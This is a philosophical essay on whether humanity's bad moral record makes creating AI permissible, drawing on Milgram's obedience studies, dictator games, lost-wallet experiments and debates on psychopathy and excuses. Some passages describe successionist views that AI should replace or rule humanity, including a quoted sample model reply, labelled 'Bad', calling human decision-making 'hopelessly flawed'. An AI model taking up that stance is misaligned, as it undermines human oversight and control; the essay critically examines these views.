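# Whether humanity's bad moral record makes creating AI permissible

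## The argument that humans are too bad for AI to make things worse

The argument from humanity's bad moral record is a reply to moral objections to artificial intelligence (AI). Critics object that AI systems will harm people, that a powerful system might escape human control, or that humans might make a machine suffer if it is capable of suffering. Proponents of the argument can accept all of these objections. They reply that humans already wage wars, keep animals in factory farms and heat the planet, and that creating AI is no worse than this, or makes so little difference that it deserves little moral concern.

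Humanity's moral record is the sum of the harms, wrongs and good deeds attributable to humans so far, including those still going on. The argument draws only on the harms and wrongs. In steps, it runs:

1. Humans have a terrible moral record, or are amoral altogether.
2. Creating AI is no worse than what the record already contains, or adds little to it.
3. Conduct that is no worse than existing conduct, or adds little to it, is permissible.
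4. So creating AI is permissible.

"Permissible" means not wrong to do, all things considered. An act can be bad in some respect and still be permissible, so a defender of the argument does not have to claim that AI is harmless. The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone, and premise 1 serves only to support premise 2. Showing that humans are better than premise 1 claims therefore weakens the case for premise 2 without refuting it. A critic can also concede every atrocity in history and still reject premise 3.

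The argument given here is a reconstruction, because no single canonical text states it in full. The philosopher Eric Dietrich's 2007 essay *After The Humans Are Gone* comes closest, but it reaches the much bolder conclusion that humans should build better machines and then go extinct. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk that guests made on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show, between 2018 and 2026. It catalogued 38 optimistic and 32 pessimistic lines of reasoning about the risk of human extinction or comparable catastrophe, and the bad-record argument is not among them. Eight speakers held that the danger lies in human misuse and not in AI acting on its own. Five held that threats such as climate change and nuclear weapons should come first. Both groups were ranking dangers, which does not establish that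 creating AI is permissible.

The argument's absence from the catalogue is weaker evidence than it looks, because the catalogue sorts arguments by causal mechanism and could easily omit one about what is permissible. More usefully, the study found that about 76% of the conclusions rested on at least one premise the speaker never stated. Value judgements were the most likely to go unstated (42.5% of them did). Premise 3 is a value judgement, and people who make the bad-record argument in public rarely state it.

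### Five versions

People run at least five claims together here. Each has a typical sentence.

- The no-worse version compares one act with others: "A species that built slave ships and hydrogen bombs has already done things as bad as training a dangerous model."
- The small-addition version compares an increment with a total: "With nuclear arsenals and a warming climate already in place, one more danger barely moves the odds."
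- The standing version concerns who may complain: "Someone who eats factory-farmed meat cannot lecture a laboratory about the suffering of its machines."
- The better-machines version compares kinds of being: "Machines would not enslave or torture anyone, so a world with more of them in charge would be an improvement."
- The amorality version takes humans out of morality's reach: "A flood does no wrong when it drowns a village, and humans are no more answerable than floods, so nothing they build can be wrong."

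The no-worse and small-addition versions can each be true while the other is false, although they sound like the same claim. A single murder adds almost nothing to the deaths of a war year, yet it is worse than nearly everything else anyone did that year. A repeat of the Atlantic slave trade would be no worse than the original, but it would add enormously to the total. Anyone who defends premise 2 has to say which comparison they mean, and premise 3 has to use the same one.

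The standing version is a form of tu quoque, the reply that a critic does the same or worse. Even if it succeeds completely, it shows only that some people should keep quiet about AI, and their objection may still be true.

The version of the argument in which machines would be better than humans has a stronger conclusion, that creating AI would be an improvement and perhaps even a duty. Successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place, often relies on this version. Shapiro, who says he used to believe in replacement, argues in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) that successionism depends on judging humanity inferior, unworthy and irredeemable. He also calls the step from "superior" to "must take over" a non sequitur. The three judgments need different evidence. A bad record may support the charge of inferiority, but "irredeemable"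 is a prediction, and past crimes can't establish it without a further claim about why humans cannot change.

The amorality version uses only the second half of premise 1 and skips premises 2 and 3. It also conflicts with the other versions, so a speaker who moves from humanity's crimes to humanity's amorality has switched arguments. If amoral beings cannot do wrong, then humans have caused immense harm but done nothing wrong, and there are no human wrongs for the creation of AI to be "no worse" than.

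### Amoral, immoral, wrong and blameworthy

An amoral agent, such as a shark, either does not recognise moral reasons or does not respond to them at all. An immoral agent, such as a thief who feels guilty but keeps the money, can respond to moral reasons but acts against them. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) describes how competing desires override people's moral intentions, a failing that philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will. Akrasia involves making a moral judgement and failing to act on it, so a record full of it would count against the claim that humans are amoral. Even Dietrich, who writes that moral corruption "infests our being", grants that sacrifice and heroism pervade human life, which means the species he condemns is immoral rather than amoral.

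"Bad" describes how things are or turn out, and "wrong" describes what someone ought not to do. An earthquake is bad even though no one has done anything wrong. A surgeon who amputates a crushed leg acts permissibly, but the result is still bad in one respect. So a list of AI's harms or humanity's harms does not settle whether creating AI is wrong.

Culpability is how much blame an agent deserves for an act, as distinct from how bad the act's results are. An engineer whose employer lies to her about the purpose of her code may help to do something wrong and deserve very little blame for it. Similarly, if humans are too flawed to know better, that could at most make the people who build AI less culpable, without settling whether they should build it.

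Premise 2 compares the act of building AI with other things people do, whereas the better-machines version compares beings. Good people do wrong things and bad people do permissible things every day, so we can't rank acts by ranking the beings who do them. Humanity is also not a single agent with a single character. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026), a paper on how a superintelligence with feelings might judge its makers, separates the treatment of selected individuals from the verdict on humanity overall, and allows that most humans act mostly morally in most of their interactions. Billions of people, many of them dead, produced humanity's moral record, but only a few companies decide whether to train a frontier model.

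### What "creating AI" covers

The term "AI" covers everything from customer-service chatbots to machines that could outthink their makers, and the argument may work for only some of them.

Today's AI systems can at least be compared with humans on the same kinds of harm. *If you worry about humanity, you should be more scared of humans* (2023), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, lists misinformation, algorithmic bias and cybersecurity breaches among the worries about AI and points out that humans have an outsized role in the same harms. It proposes adjusting the standards by which people judge AI's dangers. But it also calls those dangers real and important to address, so it does not support premise 3.

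Superintelligence is a different case because it might seize decisive control over the world (a takeover) or cause human extinction, and humans have never fully done either. *Meta-ethics and AI* defines superintelligent systems as those that can do a wide range of human cognitive tasks, including thinking about their own thinking, and that outperform every human at them. The same paper predicts that such systems will surpass humans in moral reasoning, which accounts for much of the appeal of the better-machines version of the argument. But its own account of akrasia, in which humans reason their way to the right answer and then do something else, is a reason for caution. Machines could also be skilled at moral reasoning without being moved to act on it.

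Machines that might be conscious could be moral patients, beings whose interests count morally for their own sake, so the possible victims of creating an AI would include the AI itself. Beckers, in *AAAI*, distinguishes the worry that an AI might cause humans extreme suffering from the worry that humans might cause an AI extreme suffering. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in 2010 that people should not create machines to which they would owe obligations, because such machines would divert resources from existing moral patients and risk dehumanising real people. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), which reports her view, adds that general intelligence may itself be bad for the being that has it.

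A defender of the argument might reply that flawed people create new moral patients whenever they have children, and few call this wrong. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) answers with an imagined company, OpenMind, that creates an AI called Emma. Loving parents will promote their child's happiness for the child's sake, whereas OpenMind makes Emma for its own purposes. It can foresee that fitting her to those purposes will harm her, mostly not for her benefit, and it may have to create and destroy many versions of her before one works as intended. Emma also poses a danger to humanity, which OpenMind would have to contain partly by restricting her freedom to reproduce. One can therefore think that OpenMind wrongs Emma without thinking that humans should stop having children. The defender's reply might still work for an AI whose makers cared for it as parents do.

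These cases overlap, but neither superintelligence nor consciousness requires the other. "Creating" also covers several acts, including training a system, copying it, releasing it and deleting the failures, and premise 2 could be true of training but false of deletion. A person could consistently accept the argument for a spam filter and reject it for Emma.

### The argument in circulation

Parts of the argument were easy to find in 2025 and 2026. Several appeared after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Indian Express editorial *AI can kill humanity in a decade?* listed nuclear weapons, heat waves and melting glaciers and concluded that AI "just needs to get in line". This is the small-addition version, in which AI adds little to existing dangers, though the editorial was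 also being somewhat ironic about the public's calm. *Še en konec človeštva*, a column in Slovenia's Delo, argued that a humanity unable to respond to any shared catastrophe, from Gaza to the climate, deserves AI's supremacy or its own extermination. This goes further than the standing version because it holds that humans have lost their claim to protection as well as their right to complain. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes successionists who believe that AIs could become humanity's moral superiors. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, thinks it plausible that future systems will live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human, and the blog post *AI Vs. Human Value Drift* makes a similar claim about language models already in use. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether language models follow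 their developers' written rules of behaviour, includes a sample reply, labelled "Bad", which agrees that AI control would be better than human government because human decision-making is "hopelessly flawed".

Some writers share this low opinion of humans but do not draw the conclusion. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries less about AI wiping out humanity than about some humans using it to oppress and kill others, which does not excuse anyone. Cook, in *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*, holds that the ruling class can wreck the planet without a superintelligence, and compares letting the technology industry's leaders build one to handing a toddler a bottle of bleach. He accepts a version of premise 1 about a narrower group and treats it as a reason against building a superintelligence.

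Premise 1 depends partly on evidence about whether humans are amoral, immoral or merely mediocre, and partly on whether amorality would excuse anyone. Those two questions come next. Testing premise 2 means comparing humanity's record with the creation of AI, which requires choosing a baseline, the situation against which one measures whether an act makes things worse. Premise 3 depends on whether past wrongs can make a new one less serious or permit it. The standing version is discussed after that. The better-machines version replaces premise 2 with a different claim, and its discussion covers the case for replacing humans and then whether AI or humans would do worse with power over the world. The remaining parts concern the conclusion. They cover whether a bad record counts against creating AI (Cook thinks it does), what else determines whether AI development is permissible, and how much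 of that a comparison with humans can settle.

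## Whether humans are amoral, immoral or morally mediocre

An amoral human would be stranger than most people who call humanity amoral seem to imagine. The philosopher Bernard Williams tried to describe one in *Morality* (1972), a short introduction to ethics. His chapter *The amoralist* (2014 in Cambridge University Press's online edition) starts from the question "Why should I do anything?" A person in despair might ask this because everything seems meaningless. The amoralist asks it defiantly. He has plenty of desires but doesn't see why there should be anything he ought to do.

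### What an amoralist would have to give up

Suppose a man is unmoved by any moral consideration, and his business partner cheats him. He can be furious about the money, but he can't think that the partner wronged him, since that thought relies on a standard he doesn't recognise. He may keep a promise because breaking it would lose him customers, but the promise itself gives him no reason to keep it. He never feels guilty, and he apologises only to avoid trouble. He also couldn't take part in most family arguments, since people can hardly argue even about chores without appealing to fairness.

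Williams then supposes that this man cares about his mother. Lecture notes on the chapter, in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), explain that when he looks after her because she is sick, he treats another person's need as a reason to act. He then differs from a moral person mainly in being capricious, since the same need in anyone else doesn't move him. Williams doubts that an argument could bring him fully into morality. The man would need more imagination, wider sympathies and a sense of fairness.

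Very few people are amoral in the sense of responding to nobody's needs. Many more resemble the man who loves his mother, but he already responds to the kind of reason on which morality depends. A defender of the claim that humans are amoral could reply that his love is only an attachment, like a bear's to her cubs, with nothing moral in it. The evidence for the claim would then have to come from how people treat strangers.

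Experiments with strangers provide some evidence about whether humans are amoral. An amoral agent should respond to rewards, penalties and its own comfort, but not to a victim's greater suffering or the unfairness of a division. If ordinary people do respond to suffering or unfairness for its own sake, they are not amoral, however badly they behave.

### Harm under orders

The most famous evidence for a bleak view of human character comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963). Milgram recruited 40 men from New Haven and the surrounding towns for what they thought was a study of memory. Each man played the "teacher", who read word pairs to a "learner" in the next room and gave him an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time along a panel of 30, from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. At 300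 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and after 315 volts he fell silent. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher balked, the experimenter had four set replies, which began with "Please continue" and ended with "You have no other choice, you must go on."

Milgram asked 14 psychology students what percentage of people would give shocks up to 450 volts. Their average guess was 1.2%. Of the 40 men in his experiment, 26 (65%) did, and nobody stopped before 300 volts. The men sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their flesh, and three had uncontrollable fits of nervous laughter.

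This was one of 23 versions of the experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the 21 versions in which obeying meant giving the maximum shock. Of the 740 participants, 43.6% gave it, but the rate varied greatly between versions.

| What changed | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else presses the switch while the participant reads the questions | 37 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers (actors) press the participant to go on | 29 of 40 |
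| Baseline: the learner cries out from another room | 25 of 40 |
| The learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| The participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| The learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| The participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 |

Moving the learner closer added no reward or penalty for the participants, yet obedience fell by half, which is some evidence that the learner's suffering mattered to them. It isn't conclusive, because pressing a screaming man's hand onto a metal plate would be unpleasant even for someone who didn't care about him. The last row is stronger evidence. When participants could set the shocks themselves, almost nobody chose the maximum, so most of the people who went to 450 volts in the other versions were probably not looking for a chance to hurt someone.

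The top row counts against humans more than the famous result does, because nearly everyone was willing to help with the shocks if someone else pressed the switch.

Critics have long suspected that many participants in Milgram's experiments realized the shocks were fake. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Perry, Brannigan, Wanner and Stam revisited an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than those who had doubts. An earlier study, described by PsyPost (2019), used recordings of 91 conversations held right after the sessions. Most obedient participants said they had continued because they believed the learner was not really being harmed.

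An article in Scientific American, however, reanalyses Milgram's data and reports that the great majority of participants said they had believed the shocks were real. The 40 men in the first experiment gave the pain of the last shocks an average rating of 13.42 on a 14-point scale. Participants gave all this testimony afterwards, when anyone who had shocked a stranger into silence had a strong motive to say he never believed the shocks were real. But whether the doubts were real or invented, they don't support the claim that humans are amoral. If they were real, the doubters did not knowingly torture anyone, and the believers were more inclined to stop. If the doubters invented them afterwards, they did so because they felt they needed an excuse.

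Researchers also disagree about why people obeyed. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* treats obedience as a deep-seated tendency that can override sympathy and moral training. *Engaged followership and toxic science* argues instead that participants continued because they believed in the science. It cites interviews in which 11 of 46 participants said, without prompting, that the experiment's importance had convinced them. It also notes that obedience fell to 48% in a shabby commercial office and to 20% when the person giving the orders had no academic affiliation. On this account, many participants thought they had a moral reason to continue but badly misjudged how strong it was.

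A study of the original tapes complicates that picture. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*, reports that David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to 136 sessions and checked whether the teachers followed the five steps required for each shock. None of the fully obedient participants followed all the steps throughout. They broke the rules in 48.4% of their shock sequences, often by reading the next question over the learner's screams, whereas those who eventually quit broke them in 30.6% of the sequences they completed. People devoted to science would presumably have tried to make the memory test work. Kaposi and Sumeghy suggest that the experimenter's silence about the broken rules was a form of coercion, though the tapes can't establish what anyone was thinking.

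The basic result has held up in a more recent replication, *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, in which 35 of 40 participants pressed all ten buttons they were told to press. Half of the 40 expected to swap places with the learner afterwards, which would give the learner a chance to retaliate. An amoral but prudent person would have pressed fewer buttons. Expecting to swap made no detectable difference (18 of 20 pressed every button, compared with 17 of 20 in the ordinary version), although groups of 20 are too small to rule out a modest effect.

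Milgram's experiments are good evidence that ordinary people will do serious wrong in the right setting, but much poorer evidence of what people are like in general. The share of participants who continued to the maximum shock ranged from 2.5% to 92.5%, depending on the setting.

### Honesty and fairness without orders

The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues studied everyday wrongdoing in *In a very different voice* (1997). They told female undergraduates to divide two tasks, one with pleasant consequences and one dull, between themselves and another participant. In the first study, 16 of 20 women took the pleasant task, although only one of the 20 said afterwards that this was the moral thing to do. In the second, the researchers suggested flipping a coin as a fair method. Ten women flipped it, and nine of them ended up with the pleasant task. A fair coin would favor the flipper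 at least nine times out of ten only about 1% of the time (11 chances in 1,024), so some of the women almost certainly ignored the result or reinterpreted it.

Batson (2008), in *Moral masquerades*, calls this moral hypocrisy, the goal of appearing moral while avoiding the sacrifices that being moral requires, and says his experiments found little evidence of real moral integrity. That verdict may be too harsh for this experiment. The women may have flipped the coin hoping it would favour them, and looked for a way out only when it didn't.

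Hypocrisy alone does not refute the claim that humans are amoral, since an amoral person can find a good reputation useful. Stronger evidence against it is that people also try to look moral to themselves. *Moral Hypocrisy* (Batson, Thompson and colleagues, 1999) examined how they manage this and found that they avoid comparing their behavior with their own moral standards. A person with no moral standards would have nothing to avoid, so the participants' selfishness, combined with this avoidance, fits immorality or weakness much better. However, the samples were small and consisted of students deciding about a boring task, so the findings are little guide to what people do when someone could get badly hurt.

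Economists have a simpler test, the dictator game. One player receives some money and decides how much, if any, to give to another player, who has no say. A purely selfish player gives nothing. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined 129 papers covering more than 41,000 games. On average, the dictators gave about 28% of the money. About 36% of them kept everything, 17% split the money equally and 5% gave it all away.

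So nearly two-thirds of the dictators gave something for which they got nothing back, but giving drops by about half when not even the experimenter can tell who gave what. Zhang and Ortmann, who rechecked Engel's analysis in 2014, found it robust, except that people give less when the rules also let them take money from the other player. Keeping everything may feel mean when every other option is more generous, but acceptable when one could have taken the other player's money. Some of the generosity therefore comes from a wish to look decent by the standards of the situation, though some remains even when giving is anonymous.

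Alain Cohn and three colleagues tested honesty in a field experiment, *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), by handing in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. According to The Economist, a research assistant would give a see-through card case to an employee at the reception of a bank, museum or police station, say it had turned up in the street, and hurry out. The researchers then waited to see whether the employee would contact the owner.

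Employees were more likely to report a wallet if it held money, the opposite of what we would expect if people cared only about money. According to the University of Michigan, they reported 40% of the wallets with no money and 51% of those with a small sum, and money raised the reporting rate in 38 of the 40 countries. The rate was 72% for wallets with a large sum. Neither ordinary people nor professional economists predicted this. The researchers' explanation is that people who keep a full wallet find it harder not to see themselves as thieves, and that many will give up money to avoid seeing themselves that way.

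Fear of getting caught might also grow with the amount. Concern for the owner seems to play a part too. PBS's *Humans are surprisingly honest when it comes to returning lost wallets* reports that employees wrote more often when the wallet contained a key, which is worthless to anyone but its owner. Ethics Unwrapped raises the concern that the employees had just watched someone else behave honestly and may have followed that example. Silicon Canals adds that the main outcome was an email to the owner, which is less than a returned wallet. Sending an email takes little effort, yet about half of the employees who received a modest sum didn't send one.

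### Aiming for the middle

People who give away 28% and report half the wallets are neither amoral nor especially good. In *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2019) explains this by claiming that most people aim to be about as morally good as their peers, rather than to meet a fixed standard of good or permissible conduct. They notice how the people around them typically behave and settle somewhere in that range. He considers this a somewhat bad way to live but not a terrible one.

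*On Aiming for Moral Mediocrity* (Schwitzgebel, 2014) lists the evidence behind its view that people aim to be morally mediocre. People seem to break a rule more often when they see or hear that many others break it. After doing a good deed, they may be less likely to do another, an effect psychologists call moral self-licensing. Schwitzgebel notes doubts about some of this research, so the theory shouldn't rest on it alone.

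Milgram's experiments offer better support than either. When two colleagues refused to continue, only 4 of 40 participants went up to the maximum shock, but when two colleagues urged them on, 29 of 40 did. The employees who had just watched a stranger hand in a wallet, and the dictators who gave less once they had the option of taking, may have been calibrating in the same way. An amoral person might also copy others to avoid standing out, but would have no reason to feel bad about it or to deceive himself about a coin toss.

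One objection to the theory that people aim to be morally average is that most people rate themselves as better than average. If they were aiming for average and thought they had exceeded it, they could relax their standards. But people may match their peers' behavior without consciously trying to. Employees in an office where padding expenses a little is common may gradually start doing it too, each believing that the others are worse.

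A more serious limit of Schwitzgebel's theory is that "mediocre" is a relative term. Someone of average conduct in a slaveholding town may own slaves. The theory compares people with their neighbours but doesn't specify how good the neighbours are, so it can be true of both a decent society and a monstrous one. It also means that much human wrongdoing could persist without many wicked people, because each person only has to see that everyone else is doing it.

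Schwitzgebel does not think other people's behaviour is much of an excuse for low moral ambition. He considers several defences of it, including the "Fairness Argument" (roughly, that nobody should have to do better than everyone else does), and concludes that they fail. The no-worse version of the argument about AI relies on a similar idea, but its standard is the whole of human history rather than the behaviour of one's peers.

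### A verdict on humanity as a whole

Some philosophers who defend misanthropy deny that humanity must be morally mediocre if ordinary people mostly are. David Cooper, author of *Animals and Misanthropy* (2018), uses "misanthropy" to mean a judgement that humankind has failed, morally and in other ways, rather than hatred of people, which is the everyday meaning. The judgement applies to humanity collectively, so a misanthrope in this sense can like, admire or love individual people.

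Cooper's main evidence is the treatment of animals. As Philosophy Now's *Philosophical Misanthropy* summarises his case, the plight of hundreds of billions of animals exposes many human failings, including callousness, greed and wilful ignorance. Ian James Kidd, who also defends the view, argues in *From Vices to Corruption to Misanthropy* (2023) that social practices and institutions corrupt people by encouraging them to develop vices and act on them. In Daily Philosophy's *Transhumanism and Misanthropy*, he adds that the greed and wastefulness environmentalists complain about are features of economic systems, and not necessarily of any particular person.

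Fairly decent people can together cause serious harm, for example when they produce and buy cheap chicken. The parent who buys the chicken wants to feed a family cheaply. The supermarket's buyer would lose her job if she paid twice the price for birds with more space, and the farmer has a loan to repay. None of them is cruel, and most would probably return a lost wallet, but the chicken still spends its life in a crowded shed. The shopper is in much the same position as the participants in Milgram's obedience experiments who read out the questions while someone else pressed the shock switch. Of those 40 participants, 37 continued to the end. So the finding that most individuals are fairly decent does not refute collective misanthropy, and moral mediocrity helps to explain how it could be true.

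It is unclear what calling a system greedy means if nobody in it is greedy. It may mean only that the system has bad results, but a moral verdict requires somebody to be answerable. Misanthropes can reply that wilful ignorance is a failing of individuals, since shoppers could easily find out how the chickens they eat lived and many prefer not to. That reply works, but it gives up some of the generosity towards individuals that made the collective version attractive.

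The most natural complaint about misanthropy is that it counts humanity's vices and discounts its virtues. Humans built factory farms, but they also built hospitals and animal shelters, and the people who condemn human cruelty are human as well. Svoboda, a philosopher who defends the judgement that humanity is morally bad, responds in a book with an Asymmetry Thesis, on which a morally bad deed carries more weight than a morally good one. This is somewhat plausible, since a man who pulls one stranger out of a river and pushes another in has not made up for the push with the rescue.

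But the thesis doesn't specify how much more weight bad deeds carry, and the verdict depends on this. Suppose, to simplify, that all deeds are of equal size and each bad one weighs *k* times as much as a good one. Humanity is then bad overall if more than 1/(*k* + 1) of its deeds are bad. That threshold is half if *k* is 1 but only a tenth if *k* is 9, in which case a village of kind but fallible people might count as bad. Nobody has counted the deeds or has an independent way to set *k*. A misanthrope has a stronger argument if they point to particular wrongs so large that no plausible amount of kindness elsewhere could outweigh them, as Cooper does with the treatment of animals.

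People also tend to overestimate how much vice there is in others in general. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, used archival and new data from more than 12 million responses. They found that people in at least 60 countries believe that morality is declining, and that people have believed this for at least 70 years. Yet people's ratings of their contemporaries' morality have not got worse over time. American participants in 2020 said that people in general were less kind and honest than in 2005, but that the people they knew personally had improved. Mastroianni and Gilbert attribute the illusion to two biases: people hear mostly bad news about their contemporaries, and bad events seem less bad in memory.

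This is a reason to distrust the common feeling that humans are getting worse, but it doesn't show that humans are good. The surveys measured opinions about conduct, and opinions can stay level while conduct changes, because people judge one another by the standards of their time. An American who called his neighbours decent in 1950 may have been judging them by standards that allowed segregated schools. The surveys also do little to weaken Cooper's argument, which depends on what happens to animals and not on a general impression that people are unkind.

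Even if the misanthropes are right, their verdict doesn't support the claim that humans are amoral. Cooper holds that humankind is answerable for its failings, which an amoral creature such as a shark can't be. Kidd defines misanthropy as a verdict on humankind "as it has come to be", which leaves room for humanity to improve. Dietrich's claim that evolution fixed human vice in place is separate and needs its own evidence. Someone who accepts the misanthropic verdict can despair, conclude with David Benatar that people should stop having children, or campaign to close the farms.

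## Whether amorality would excuse humanity

Defenders of AI development who appeal to humanity's bad moral record face a dilemma. If the experiments had come out differently and humans were amoral, they might do nothing wrong by building AI, but they would also have no past wrongs to compare it with. If humans can respond to moral reasons, their record is as bad as it looks, but they are also responsible for their machines.

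If humans were amoral, the argument could still compare harms instead of wrongs. Amoral humans would still have killed and starved one another in enormous numbers, and the deaths would be just as bad for the people who died. However, the argument is meant to show that creating AI is permissible. A shark that bites a swimmer does nothing wrong, but it would be odd to call the bite permissible. Comparing harms might help us judge how bad AI would be, but an amoral species would have no use for the conclusion that it may create AI.

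One could also argue that humans are only partly amoral. They might respond to the needs of people in front of them but be unable to respond to the interests of distant strangers, future generations or unfamiliar kinds of mind. They would then be responsible for much of their record but not for creating AI. This fits some of the evidence, since Milgram's participants were far more willing to help with the shocks when someone else pressed the switch. But responding weakly to a reason is different from not responding at all. The people who build AI have argued about its dangers for years, and some, like Jacob Coxon, have warned about them in public. It is hard to believe that people in his position cannot see the reasons against building it.

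### Responding to reasons

In an influential account, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that responsibility for an act requires "guidance control", which means the process leading to the act is the agent's own and responds suitably to reasons. As *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* explains, the agent needn't have been able to do something else. Suppose a gangster secretly puts a chip in a man's brain that will make him rob a shop if he hesitates. The man never hesitates, so the chip does nothing, and he robs the shop for the money. He couldn't have avoided robbing it, but he is still responsible, because his own reasoning led him to do it.

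Even if evolution or commercial competition made AI inevitable, that alone would not excuse the people who chose to build it. We would still have to ask whether their reasoning could respond to reasons against building it.

Fischer and Ravizza divide this ability into two parts. Receptivity is the ability to recognise reasons, and they require a fairly regular pattern of it that includes some moral reasons. Reactivity is the ability to act on the reasons one recognises, and they require only that, in at least one possible situation, the same process would lead the agent to act differently because there was sufficient reason to.

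Most of Milgram's obedient participants probably meet this standard. Obedience fell sharply when the learner was a friend or relative, or when fellow teachers refused to go on. Each version used different people, so we can't know what any one of them would have done in another version, but such a sharp drop would be surprising if most people were unable to react to reasons. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* objects that Fischer and Ravizza require too little control, and that responsible people must respond to reasons much more regularly. By that standard, a man who would have stopped for his brother but for nobody else might deserve less blame, but he would still be a poor example of an amoral agent.

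### The dispute about psychopaths

Psychopaths are the usual test case, because they can often reason well about how to get what they want while seeming unmoved by how their actions affect others. In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, the philosopher Sinnott-Armstrong separates two senses of responsibility. An act is attributable to someone if it expresses their character, and psychopaths' crimes clearly express theirs. Someone is accountable if it is appropriate to blame and punish them, and he doubts that it is appropriate to blame and punish psychopaths.

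Sinnott-Armstrong and his collaborators tested whether words such as "murder" automatically triggered a negative response in prisoners. The response takes less than a second, so it is hard to fake. Prisoners low in psychopathy showed it, while those high in psychopathy showed little or none, although they reacted normally to unpleasant things that had nothing to do with morality. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes from this that psychopaths can recite moral rules without appreciating them.

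Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, also thinks at least some psychopaths deserve much less blame than other offenders. He discusses a test of whether people can tell moral rules from conventions. Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting is not. In a small study of prisoners by the psychologist James Blair, psychopaths tended to say that every transgression was wrong whatever the authorities said, possibly because they wanted to seem reformed. Later researchers removed that incentive by telling prisoners that exactly half of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules. Psychopathy then made no difference to how well they sorted the acts.

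Levy replies that the new test measured the ability to predict what other people will call wrong. An anthropologist can do this for a village without sharing its morality, and a clever psychopath could do the same. In fact, intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the prisoners' answers. He adds that psychopaths have trouble imagining themselves in the past and future, so they may not fully grasp what a person is or what it means to harm one. When they hurt someone, their intention may be closer to that of an ordinary person hurting an animal.

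Other philosophers think that blame requires less understanding than this. A psychopath who treats someone's pain as no reason to stop shows contempt for that person, whether or not he has the moral concepts to describe it. Gary Watson imagines Psychlops, a simple monster that can judge only what tastes good and how to get it. It is dangerous but not malicious. Human psychopaths have colleagues and families, make plans, and can set out to defeat someone, which makes it easier to see malice in what they do.

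Psychopaths may not be amoral. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, people from the general community who scored high on psychopathy were as likely as low scorers to judge physical harm impermissible. Yet the high scorers reported threatening and bullying people, and using force to get money or goods. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, likewise found that psychopathic traits were associated with different choices but not different judgements. People who think harm is wrong and cause it anyway are immoral rather than amoral. *Responsibility status of the psychopath* argues that the philosophical dispute matters only if someone could govern their life rationally without any grasp of moral reasons.

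Whoever is right about psychopaths, the excuse fits humanity poorly. Sinnott-Armstrong estimates that psychopaths make up less than 1% of the population, and he argues for excusing them because they differ from other people. Even among the prisoners he discusses, those low in psychopathy responded normally to moral wrongs.

### What an excuse leaves in place

Lawyers distinguish an excuse from a justification. Someone who kills in self-defence may have a justification, which means that the killing was not wrong. Someone who kills during a psychotic episode may have an excuse, which means that the killer deserves little or no blame but does not suggest that they were entitled to kill.

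Sinnott-Armstrong would have courts find psychopaths not guilty by reason of insanity, or on similar grounds, and then confine them securely, because releasing them would be disastrous. In a reply to a reader, he says that a psychopath still has some reason not to cause intense pain, even if the psychopath denies it. If the same applies to humanity, its record could consist of wrongs for which nobody deserves blame, and creating AI could be another such wrong.

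Some philosophers would say instead that agents who cannot respond to moral reasons have no moral duties and so cannot do wrong. If humans are such agents, the makers of AI would do no wrong, just as a shark does no wrong when it attacks a swimmer. But this would not give anyone else a reason to let them proceed, since people put up nets to keep sharks away from beaches without blaming the sharks.

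### Being unable and finding it hard

The principle that "ought implies can" offers another possible excuse. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, such as jumping to the Moon, an example Marks gives in *An Amoral Manifesto (Part II)*. He argues that if all humans were complete egoists, they would be unable to be moral, and morality would be a sham. He doubts that humans are complete egoists, because evolution plausibly favoured people who cared about their group.

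But even complete egoists could refrain from creating AI because they feared a fine or wanted to stay alive, though they might be unable to refrain out of concern for others. If "can" means being able to do the act for any reason, an egoist can fulfil a duty not to build a dangerous machine. Marks's argument depends on the stronger claim that morality also requires a moral motive. Refraining also takes none of the considerable money and skilled work needed to train a frontier model.

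Companies more often say that they cannot stop because a rival would carry on. The head of an AI laboratory who believes her next model is too dangerous to train can cancel her own training run but not her rival's, though she may lose customers, staff and perhaps her job if she does. "Ought implies can" therefore rules out a duty to stop all AI development by herself, but not a duty to stop her own part in it. Whether she has that duty depends partly on what her rival would do, because that affects the consequences of stopping, but it doesn't affect her ability to stop.

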